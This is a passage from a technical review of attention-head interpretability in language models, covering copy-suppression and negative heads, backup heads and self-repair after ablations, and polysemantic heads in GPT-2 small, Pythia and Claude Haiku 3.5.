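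Negation is another case where a model has to move away from an obvious answer. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined five heads that help make the original answer less likely once a question contains a "not". Restoring the heads' outputs to their values on the version without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift between the original and the alternative answer, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. For one of the heads, 31.13, restoring only what it took from the answer tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129, so this head seems to suppress a word in the text. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B-IT, five heads accounted for 29.5% of the shift, but random heads accounted for 12.0%, so the effect is less specific to the chosen heads. The paper does not assume that the five heads share a role.

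MLPs can also suppress answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when models count the characters in a word, late layers lower the probability of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the heads of the final layer removed about 9% of the probability and the last two MLPs about 4% and 8%. In a LLaMA model, the final MLP removed about 7.5% and the final heads only 0.2%. This suppression causes mistakes, and the measurements don't show that the model is lowering the probability of a word it has copied, so a late drop in the correct answer's score is not enough to identify a copy-suppression head.

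### Why models form these heads

McDougall and colleagues explain what head 10.7 does, but say they don't know why training produces it. They offer three theories.

One possible explanation is a more precise version of hedging. When a model is already nearly certain, becoming more certain lowers its loss only slightly if it is right but raises it a lot if it is wrong, so training may favour heads that reduce overconfidence. In GPT-2 small, most heads make the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head. The paper also states that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident. This contradicts the main finding, since removing a head that lowers confidence should raise it, so one of the two statements probably contains a sign error. The effect on confidence could still be a by-product, since any head that pushes down the model's leading prediction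 will tend to make the model less certain.

Another theory is that these heads correct naive copying. A word that has appeared once in a text becomes more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words indiscriminately and later heads may learn to cancel the excess. The proverb is an example of the error this would fix. If the theory is right, suppression should develop along with copying or after it.

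Dahiya and Blondin found that copying developed before suppression in Pythia. Early in training, the 160M, 410M and 1B models go through a phase of preferring the repeated name, John, to the correct one, Mary. At its lowest point, after 2,000 training steps, the 160M model chose Mary in only 31.7% of prompts. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average improved the logit difference by 0.804. Head 8.9, the later suppressor, placed less than 1% of its attention on the second John. A thousand steps later it placed 85% there, and the model was recovering. Transplanting the mature head's weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.849. Across the three models, such transplants closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and the fully trained model.

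These results show that copying causes errors before suppression develops and that a mature suppressor can fix many of them. They don't show that the errors caused the suppressor to form. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that the training data might instead favour learning copying first. Their suppressors also attend to the wrong name, unlike head 10.7, so the findings may not carry over to heads that suppress the correct name.

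A small model trained to sort lists gives some evidence against the idea that suppressing heads correct other heads' errors. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), one head copied tokens and another attended to the same tokens and suppressed them, but the two worked in parallel, so the suppressing head could not read the copying head's output or react to errors in it. It adjusted the copying head's effect slightly, and switching it off raised the model's loss a little. This fits the calibration theory better, though such heads may form for different reasons in a toy model without GPT-2's layered structure.

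The remaining theory is that negative heads may have formed to counteract a bias towards repeating the current word. GPT-2 starts with this bias because it uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a token's input vector also raises that token's own score. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2, which all share the matrix in this way. Pythia uses separate matrices and still has copy suppression, so a shared matrix may strengthen these heads but can't be the only reason they form. Pythia was also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't necessary for copy suppression either.

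The function words that head 10.7 fails to suppress do not help decide between the theories. Models have little reason to copy "of" or "the" just because the word appeared earlier, which fits the naive-copying theory. But these words also tend to have short vectors in W_U, which could make the model less confident about them and weaken its bias towards repeating them. McDougall and colleagues add that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. To test the naive-copying theory directly, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

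## Backup heads and compensation after a knockout

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the logit difference fell by only 5%. The negative heads lowered it less than before, and 10.7 even began to raise it. Several heads that had raised it only slightly became the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues classed eight of them as backup name movers.

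In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on prompts with a single sentence frame, setting the name movers' output to zero instead of an average. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again and froze the eight heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, about half the 1.11 one might expect from the growth in the heads' direct effect. Other components probably compensated for the freezing.

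### Eight heads with different behaviour

In the undamaged model, Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and the first John and copy both names, so they do little to favor one over the other. Head 11.2 attends more to the first John and raises John's score.

The paper's main text says the remaining head, 9.7, which attends to the second John, copies John, while the appendix says it writes negatively, which would lower John's score. The appendix is probably right, because Wang and colleagues selected 9.7 for raising the logit difference. If it copied John, it would lower the logit difference with or without the name movers, unless a later MLP reversed its effect. Removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change the output of 9.7, because heads in the same layer all read the residual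 stream before any of them writes to it.

Head 9.0 is also in layer 9, so it can't respond to the knockout either. Any change in the measured effect of these two heads must come from how later MLPs and the final layer norm process the same output. This also applies to the S-inhibition heads, which are in layers 7 and 8, before the name movers. Some of them directly raised the logit difference after the knockout. The search after the knockout therefore found heads that contribute when the name movers are missing, including some whose behaviour had not changed.

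### What the later heads respond to

The heads that change must somehow detect the loss of the name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that negative heads and backup heads respond in opposite ways.

Once the name movers stop copying a name, negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less. To test this in GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activity from prompts that had three different names. Negative head 10.7 then attended to Mary only 0.08 more than to the first John, and negative head 11.10 only 0.0006 more. The name movers therefore account for nearly all of these heads' preference for Mary.

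To measure how much this contributes to the compensation, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct effect on the logit difference before the knockout (x) with its direct effect afterwards (y). The share due to head c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i).

The 39% attributed to negative heads is the combined share of 10.7 and 11.10. The paper's text describes this as the result of removing all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. The caption is more plausible, because removing name mover 10.0 could not affect 10.7, which is in the same layer. The 39% comes from one task in one model, so it is not a general estimate of how much compensation comes from copy suppression.

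Less suppression should bring a negative head's effect on the logit difference closer to zero, but it can't by itself explain why Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 had a positive effect after the knockout. To have a positive effect, the head must have started lowering John's score more than Mary's, perhaps because the model predicted John more strongly without the name movers.

Backup heads attend to a name less when the name movers copy it. When the copying stops, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they computed

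MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E),

where W_OV comes from the name mover and W_QK from the later head. The entries estimate how much copying one name makes the later head attend to each name in the text. The researchers used 141 names and ranked the entry for the copied name against the others. Ranks near 1 mean that the later head attends to the name being copied, and ranks near 141 mean that it avoids that name. Negative heads tended towards the first pattern and backup heads towards the second.

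Part of the name movers' output points along Mary's column of the unembedding matrix W_U and raises her score. When McDougall and colleagues removed this part and passed the change only to the queries of later heads, most backup heads barely responded. In another experiment, they added the output of name mover 9.9 to a later head's query input at different strengths. Negative heads attended to Mary more as the strength increased, even when they received only the part along her unembedding direction. Backup heads showed no such regular response to that part. They must be responding to something else that the name movers write, which the researchers could not identify.

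The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 lowers a token's score, 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. On OpenWebText, removing all of 10.7's effects through later components raised the model's loss about twice as much as removing all of them except the route through 11.10. When the researchers cut that route but left 10.7's own output in place, both heads suppressed the same tokens too much in total. Oddly, the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions hardly differed between the two cases.

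### Self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. After the IOI study, McGrath and colleagues found it on a larger scale in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They removed whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B while it completed factual statements, and found that later layers compensated. They also found that late MLPs partly cancel what earlier layers write, and that this cancelling weakens when an earlier layer is removed.

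Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. A negative value for a head that was helping means that later components also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda don't count as self-repair.

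Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in later layers of models of several sizes and families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for a single head. On some tokens it was negligible, while on others it exceeded the head's original effect and the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit when they removed it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

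One cause involves no other head or MLP changing what it does. Before the model computes its logits, the final layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else changes,

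Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole logit.

To test this, Rushing and Nanda examined head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with an average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across models and many layers, they estimated that rescaling amounts to about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. Elsewhere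 they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling matters much less for IOI. It multiplies the scores of both names by the same factor, so a 2% change would turn a logit difference of 3.56 into 3.63. Gong and colleagues checked this by holding the layer norm's scaling factors fixed during their knockouts. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance and stood out from other heads more clearly than before.

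Individual neurons in the MLPs also contribute to self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Negative heads contribute to self-repair in a similar way, by suppressing less when the earlier head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most effective neuron on a given token compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. But different neurons were responsible on different text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, even the neuron that ranked among the top ten most often did so on only 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

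Self-repair makes a head look less important in a knockout than it is. Rushing and Nanda think this rarely misleads researchers looking for circuits, because the important heads matter so much more than the others that they still stand out after partial repair. The name movers are an exception because the model compensates almost completely for their loss. Wang and colleagues found them by their direct effect on the output, and a search based on knocking out the whole class might have missed them.

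### A switch or a steady response

An ordinary knockout compares only two states, so it can't test whether a backup head is inactive until another head fails, as the name "backup" suggests. A head that switches on when the name movers fail can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to their output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the name movers' output gradually. They paired each IOI prompt with one in which the names had changed places, so that the correct answer was the other name. If a is a name mover's output on the first prompt and a′ its output on the second, they set the output to

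a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

At λ = 1 this is the normal output. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and favours neither name, and at λ = −1 it supports the wrong name. The researchers changed 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the contribution E of each later head to the logit difference. They then fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = b + γλ,

where b is the head's contribution at λ = 0. If γ is negative, the head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers contribute less. A head that switched on at some point would give a flat line followed by a rise.

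Seven of the ten circuit heads tested in layers 10 and 11 fitted a sloping line, all with negative slopes. The table lists eight of the ten. The descriptions of the backup heads come from Wang and colleagues.

| Head | Class | Behaviour in the undamaged model | Slope γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Lowers Mary's score | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | Favours the first John | −0.127 |
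| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Copies both names | −0.084 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | Copies Mary | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | Copies both names | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Resembles a name mover | −0.012 (not reliably different from 0) |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Resembles a name mover | −0.004 (not reliably different from 0) |

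(The two missing heads are 11.10, whose response is not a straight line, and 11.6, which the 2026 paper lists as a backup head although the 2022 circuit does not include it.)

The slopes do not match the classes well. Head 10.7 responds about seven times as strongly as any other head. Name mover 10.0 responds in the same direction as the backup heads and more strongly than several of them. Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 respond most. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly respond, although they resemble name movers more than 11.2 and 10.2 do.

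Ahmad and colleagues argue that these heads always oppose the name movers to some extent, and that a knockout only releases this opposition rather than making the model recruit anything new. The result for 11.10 gives this some support. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the researchers lowered λ, but when they controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, its response became linear and nearly four times as steep. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of 11.10's response, which agrees with the earlier finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

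The measurements by Gong and colleagues also point to a steady response. The direct effect of the backup heads grew as the researchers removed more name movers. It was 0.57 before they removed any, so the backup heads were already active as a group.

But the experiment may miss part of what backup heads do. Moving λ from 1 to −1 changes which name the name movers support, but keeps whatever their output has in common for the two names. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads hardly use the direction that raises Mary's score. If backup heads respond to a general sign that some name has already been copied, the swap would leave that sign in place. This could explain why 10.1 and 10.6 barely respond. It could also partly explain why 10.7, which reacts to the particular name being copied, is so dominant here, when the two negative heads together accounted for only 39% of the compensation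 in 2023.

The evidence for a straight line is also limited to λ between −1 and 1, where the name movers' output stays within its normal range. The line accurately predicted intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting, but other smooth curves might have done so too. The choice of reference run also matters, since all ten heads passed their test under another convention. Their results make a sudden switch unlikely within this range but can't rule out a different response when the name movers' output is missing altogether.

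Pythia-410M shows a similar gradual pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed, one at a time, ten of the model's retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from earlier text. The backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. But when the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to the chosen backup heads, those backup heads did not take over. In this model, the effect of the removal seems to reach the backup heads through other components, whereas the weights of GPT-2 small suggest a direct connection from the name movers.

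### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup behaviour, since a model trained with it might learn to keep spare heads for the same job. The hypothesis was reasonable for GPT-2, but Rushing and Nanda found self-repair throughout the Pythia family, which was trained without dropout. Pythia-410M also has heads that take over from others after a knockout. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

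Some self-repair may have no purpose. Layer norm rescaling follows from the model's mathematics, and a negative head suppresses less after a knockout because its usual target is gone. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of pushing a model into states it never reaches on real text.

A more general explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. Several heads in different layers can make the same correction. If the correction hasn't been made yet, an early head would make it and leave a signal that it is complete, which makes later heads do less. Removing the early head would also remove this signal, so a later head would make the correction instead.

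The hypothesis that a head's output marks a job as finished fits the backup heads well. To look for other examples, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the residual stream that it reads. Some heads then wrote less in the direction of the correct token, as expected. In GPT-2 medium, head 21.1 behaved this way, and the reduction grew with the amount added. Other heads wrote more, which the hypothesis does not explain as easily.

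The hypothesis also doesn't fit every class. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to compensate for missing previous-token or induction heads. S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain this way, because they are part of a sequence in which each class depends on the one before it. Later evidence on induction heads is more favourable to the hypothesis. Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads from eight models other than GPT-2 and looked for heads that then became more important. In all eight models, adding these heads to the circuit helped it reproduce the full model's response to the knockout better than adding random heads did.

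### Separate class or ordinary name movers

The backup heads might be a distinct kind of component, or they might be name movers that happen to do little on IOI prompts because earlier heads have already done the work. Gong and colleagues' search method gives some support to the idea of a distinct group. For each head u, they computed

growth(u) = effect of removing u once the name movers are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model,

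where the effect is the size of the change in the model's whole output. The method doesn't use the class labels or the correct answer. Even so, a documented backup head outranked another head with a probability of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard methods they tried on the intact model. The researchers also removed other sets of three heads that were in similar layers and did similar damage. The backup heads then ranked no higher than chance (0.40), so their response is specific to losing the name movers.

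The match with the 2022 class is still partial. Four of the eight documented heads were among the top eight by growth, and six were among the top 20. Freezing the method's top eight after the knockout removed 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. Heads outside the class must therefore account for much of the repair.

The backup heads are also easier to recognise without a knockout than their name suggests. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of the intact model by how closely the strength of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and a documented backup head outranked another head with a probability of 0.93. This fits the weight comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues, in which the backup heads had similar queries and keys but dissimilar outputs, so they seem to attend to similar things but write different information.

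Rushing and Nanda provide the most direct evidence that backup heads are ordinary name movers. They found that backup heads also move names on other text, even without a knockout. They then gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, bypassing the layers in between. The backup heads began to move names, so the output of those layers is largely what keeps them from doing so on IOI prompts.

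This describes the four heads that resemble name movers better than a separate class does. It fits less well for 11.2, which favours John in the undamaged model, and for 9.7, which attends to a different position and cannot react to the knockout. Induction heads show a similar overlap between backups and regular members of a class. Gong and colleagues completed the circuits in the eight other models with the induction heads that had the next-highest scores, and these heads also contributed to the behaviour. The heads chosen by growth did better than these in only five of the eight models.

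## Heads that do several jobs

Some attention heads do unrelated things in different contexts, so a single role name describes only part of what they do. Researchers call these heads polysemantic, and heads with a single function monosemantic.

The clearest small case is head 1.4 of a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. In 2023, researchers traced how this model completes the documentation of a Python function. Suppose a function's definition lists the arguments load, size, files and last, and its documentation has a line beginning "param size". The next line begins "param", and the best continuation is "files", because documentation usually follows the order of the definition. On a harder version of the task, the model ranked the right name first in 56% of cases, and a circuit of eight heads did so in 42%, compared with 17% by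 chance.

Head 1.4 has two roles in that circuit. In the definition, at the comma after "size", it attends mainly to "size" and records it there. It also attends to a few earlier tokens, so the researchers called it a fuzzy previous-token head. Head 2.0 then copies that record to the position of "files". In the documentation, at the last "param", head 1.4 acts like an induction head and attends to "size", the word that followed the previous "param". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this information to find "files", the argument that came after "size" in the definition, and copy it to the output.

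In both places the head moves the identity of "size", so its OV circuit may be doing the same thing. The difference is where it attends. To find out what determines this, the researchers used short token sequences of the form S A B C S. Head 1.4 attended to A, as an induction head would, when S was "param" or an indented line break. When S was a comma, it attended mostly to the comma and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it was idle and attended to the start-of-text marker. The current token alone does not determine where the head attends, because replacing C with an equals sign made it do induction from a comma too.

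A follow-up analysis of ordinary text used 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave about five million rows of attention, one for each position a head attends from. A row was assigned to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Rows attending to the last few tokens were the most common, followed by rows where the head idled and rows that fitted no category. At some indented line breaks, about 87% of rows fitted no category, and many of these seemed to show attention to an earlier line break with a bigger indent.

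The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the one position where the behaviour should occur, they redirected the head's attention to the start of the text.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indent | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous tokens | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

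Redirecting the head at other positions made little difference. All three behaviours therefore affect the model's predictions, at least on prompts designed to bring them out. How one QK circuit produces all three remains unexplained.

### Counting jobs in GPT-2 small

Nobody can repeat this work by hand for every behaviour of every head. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. They trained one for each layer:

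1. Record what each of the layer's 12 heads has gathered through its attention, just before the head's output matrix. This is 64 numbers per head. Joined end to end, they make a vector z of 768 numbers.
2. For each feature i on the list, compute a strength f_i = max(0, w_i · z + b_i), where w_i and b_i are learned.
3. Rebuild the vector as z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i, where d_i is the feature's direction, with length one.
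4. Train the network to rebuild z accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.
5. Read the passages on which a feature is strongest and decide what it stands for.

On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer. Putting the rebuilt vectors back into the model preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, compared with setting the layer's attention output to zero. The researchers judged 80% of a sample of features to be interpretable. The share was lowest in layer 8, at 60%.

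Since z consists of 12 blocks, one per head, so does each feature's direction. The researchers measured how much of feature i belongs to head k by the length of the corresponding block:

h_{i,k} = ‖d_{i,k}‖ / Σ_j ‖d_{i,j}‖.

For each head, researchers took the ten features with the largest share and checked whether all ten were closely related. They were in only 14 heads. The other 130 heads (90%) had at least two unrelated kinds of feature among their ten, and the researchers concluded that these heads do at least two different tasks.

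The "at least 90%" in the paper's abstract could be too high or too low. It would be too high if the autoencoder had learned some features that the model does not use, or if the person reading the features missed what they had in common. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. The figure would be too low if some of the 14 heads have other jobs that do not show up in their top ten features. The share h_{i,k} favours features that belong almost entirely to one head, so a job that a head shares with several others would rarely reach its top ten. The count also does not measure how often a head does each job, so a head that copies names on most text and completes web addresses once in a million tokens would count as polysemantic.

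Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, but its top features suggested two other jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers built a dataset for each job and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance most on both datasets. Copying digits and copying names might be one general copying function, but the characters in a web address are not copied from the text, so the head seems to have at least two separate functions. This test covered only one head and compared it only with others in its layer.

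### One class, two kinds of induction head

Comparing the features of heads 5.1 and 5.5 led to the distinction between induction heads that need a long match and those that need only a short one. The top features of 5.1 mostly respond when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, as when "A B" follows an earlier "A B C". To test this, Kissane and colleagues varied the length of the match in random sequences. With one matching token, 5.1 placed less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that should come next, but with longer matches it placed over 0.7 there. Head 5.5 placed about 0.7 of its attention there with only one matching token.

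They found the same difference in real text. In passages with a long match, they replaced the second-to-last matching token, which left a match of only one token. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 stayed at 0.43.

This may explain why head 5.1 has the highest induction score in the model but is missing from the IOI circuit, which includes head 5.5. The standard induction test repeats a whole random sequence, so almost every position has a long match. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the match is only one token long, because "and" precedes the first John and a comma precedes the second. A head that needs two matching tokens would do little on this sentence. Wang and colleagues could not have learned this from the attention scores they used to check the class.

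### What the induction layers tell the S-inhibition heads

Kissane and colleagues used the features to find out what the position signal in the IOI circuit depends on. They removed the layer 5 features one at a time, and removing any of three clearly lowered the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated word according to whether its first mention came before or after "and". This suggested that the signal depends only on which side of "and" John first appeared.

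They tested this by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second John with output from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting the same outputs to zero. The other set changed only "and" to "alongside", and preserved just 43%.

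The 93% is strong evidence that neither a name's absolute position nor the distance between its two mentions matters much. The 43% shows that the word "and" contributes a good deal, so the signal cannot simply be "first name" or "second name". But part of the signal remained after the change to "alongside", perhaps because the model treats that word as a weaker "and" or because there is also a signal about order. The experiments in *Talking Heads* also seem to require some signal beyond "and", since a few directions could steer a name mover to individual items in a list of objects.

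The finding describes the induction heads' role in IOI more specifically than "pointing at the first John" does. But it covers only the outputs of layers 5 and 6, and the autoencoders do not explain why any head attends where it does.

### Other relations in the weights of name movers

Autoencoders depend on the text that researchers run through the model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) avoids this by reading a head's possible outputs from its weights, with a method called MAPS. For each head, it computes

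M = W_U W_OV W_E,

a simpler version of the matrix that McDougall and colleagues computed for head 10.7. Column s again gives the head's effect on each token's score when it attends to token s. To test for a relation R, such as country to capital, the method takes a list D_R of word pairs (s, t), such as France and Paris, and calculates

φ_R = (1/|D_R|) Σ_{(s,t)} 1[t is among the top k entries in column s].

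In GPT-2 models, k is 1 for copying and 10 for other relations. A head counts as implementing a relation if φ_R is at least 15%. Reversing the sign of M tests whether a head suppresses the relation.

MAPS identified all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also found many other relations in each of these five heads. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that move names also map a year to the next one, or a country to its language or capital.

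Larger models seem to divide the work more. The study tested 20 relations in four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying) in six models. Among heads with at least one relation, it measured the share with relations from several categories:

| Model | Heads with relations from several categories |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
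| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

These models differ in more than size. Llama-3.1 8B is much smaller than the 70B version but has the same share, possibly because heads in both share keys and values within groups. The test also used larger values of k for Llama.

A head can score on several relations while doing only one job. For example, a head that promotes words associated with whatever it attends to would turn France into both Paris and French. This may apply to negative head 10.7, which suppresses close relatives of the attended word as well as the word itself. A threshold of 15% also lets in heads that fail on most pairs, which further weakens a long list of relations as evidence of separate jobs.

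Like the copy score, φ_R does not account for where a head attends. In GPT-2 xl, the name-copying scores correlated at 0.97 with what heads wrote when the researchers forced them to attend to the name, and at 0.70 when they attended normally. In GPT-2 small, for example, the weights of head 8.11, which belongs to none of the IOI classes, copy 88% of names. The head copied 23% of names when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 92% after two examples of names being repeated.

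Removing heads confirmed that the relations matter. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads that scored for the country-to-capital relation cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, whereas removing random heads left it at 95%. Removing the 75 heads hardly changed accuracy on other tasks, but the study had chosen tasks that shared less than 15% of those heads. The result therefore does not show how removing a head that does two jobs affects its second job.

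### Inside the three name movers

The QK circuit of a head can be divided in a similar way. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the weights of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small by singular value decomposition and gave each of the resulting directions a mask m_i between 0 and 1. It then trained the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ_i |m_i|,

where p is the normal model's prediction, p_m is the prediction with the masks in place, and λ sets how strongly the training favours small masks. The first term keeps the model's behaviour the same, and the second removes directions it can do without.

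With 91% of its directions removed, the model still matched its original prediction on 77% of IOI prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. The study then examined the directions with high mask values in the QK circuits of the three name movers.

| Head | Direction | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.6 | 1 | The first token of the text, 20–25 times as strongly as later ones |
| 9.6 | 7 | Names (+3.52 on average) over actions such as "went" (−4.44) |
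| 9.6 | 28 | Names, usually more at their first mention |
| 9.9 | 1 and 7 | The first token |
| 9.9 | 51 | Names, especially early ones |
| 9.9 | 16 | First mentions over repeated ones |
| 10.0 | 1 and 5 | The first token |
| 10.0 | 6 | Names and places over verbs and function words |

The study concludes that each head performs several independent computations, but in these heads the computations look more like parts of a single task, which "name mover" still describes well. Their values add up to one attention score, and a head that copies the remaining name has to distinguish names from other words and avoid the repeated name. The directions that favour the first token may give the head something to attend to when there is no name to copy.

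Some of the descriptions are also imprecise. Direction 28 in head 9.6 is described as marking important entities, but its values for "and" (2.92 to 3.85) are higher than its value for the second mention of Kevin (2.07). The study acknowledges that it offers no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the model's own units, and that it does not establish what each direction causes.

Another task in the same paper gives better evidence for a second job. In this task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Head 9.7, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, has an OV direction that raises "he" and "his". The direction's activity averaged +0.115 when "he" was right and −0.453 when "she" was right. Replacing the activity of the directions that favour "he", including this one, with their average from sentences where "she" was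 right turned 8.9% of the model's "he" predictions into "she".

Swapping all the directions related to gender had a larger effect, changing 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". The paper emphasises complete reversals, but to get them the researchers had to amplify the directions, up to five times for the "she" sentences. Head 9.7 probably contributes to choosing pronouns, but its effect at normal strength is modest.

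### A line-width head and two harder cases

Larger models also have polysemantic heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, inspected heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work had found an early-layer head that helps the model track the width of a line of text, measured in characters since the last line break. On a broad range of text, the same head shows three behaviours:

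- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is the behaviour that measures line width.
- In a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

The last two behaviours are similar, since both connect the pieces of something the model has split up. To see whether the head treats them differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. All three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Most of the examples they examined fitted one of the three behaviours.

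The researchers treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A more direct test would split the head into several heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original. Even the simplest-looking behaviour had an unexpected limit. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

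A second head in the same model had seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, but its activity formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. In every case the researchers examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Its key weights also map the features for different kinds of relevant content close together, although these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad job, but they are not sure, partly because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

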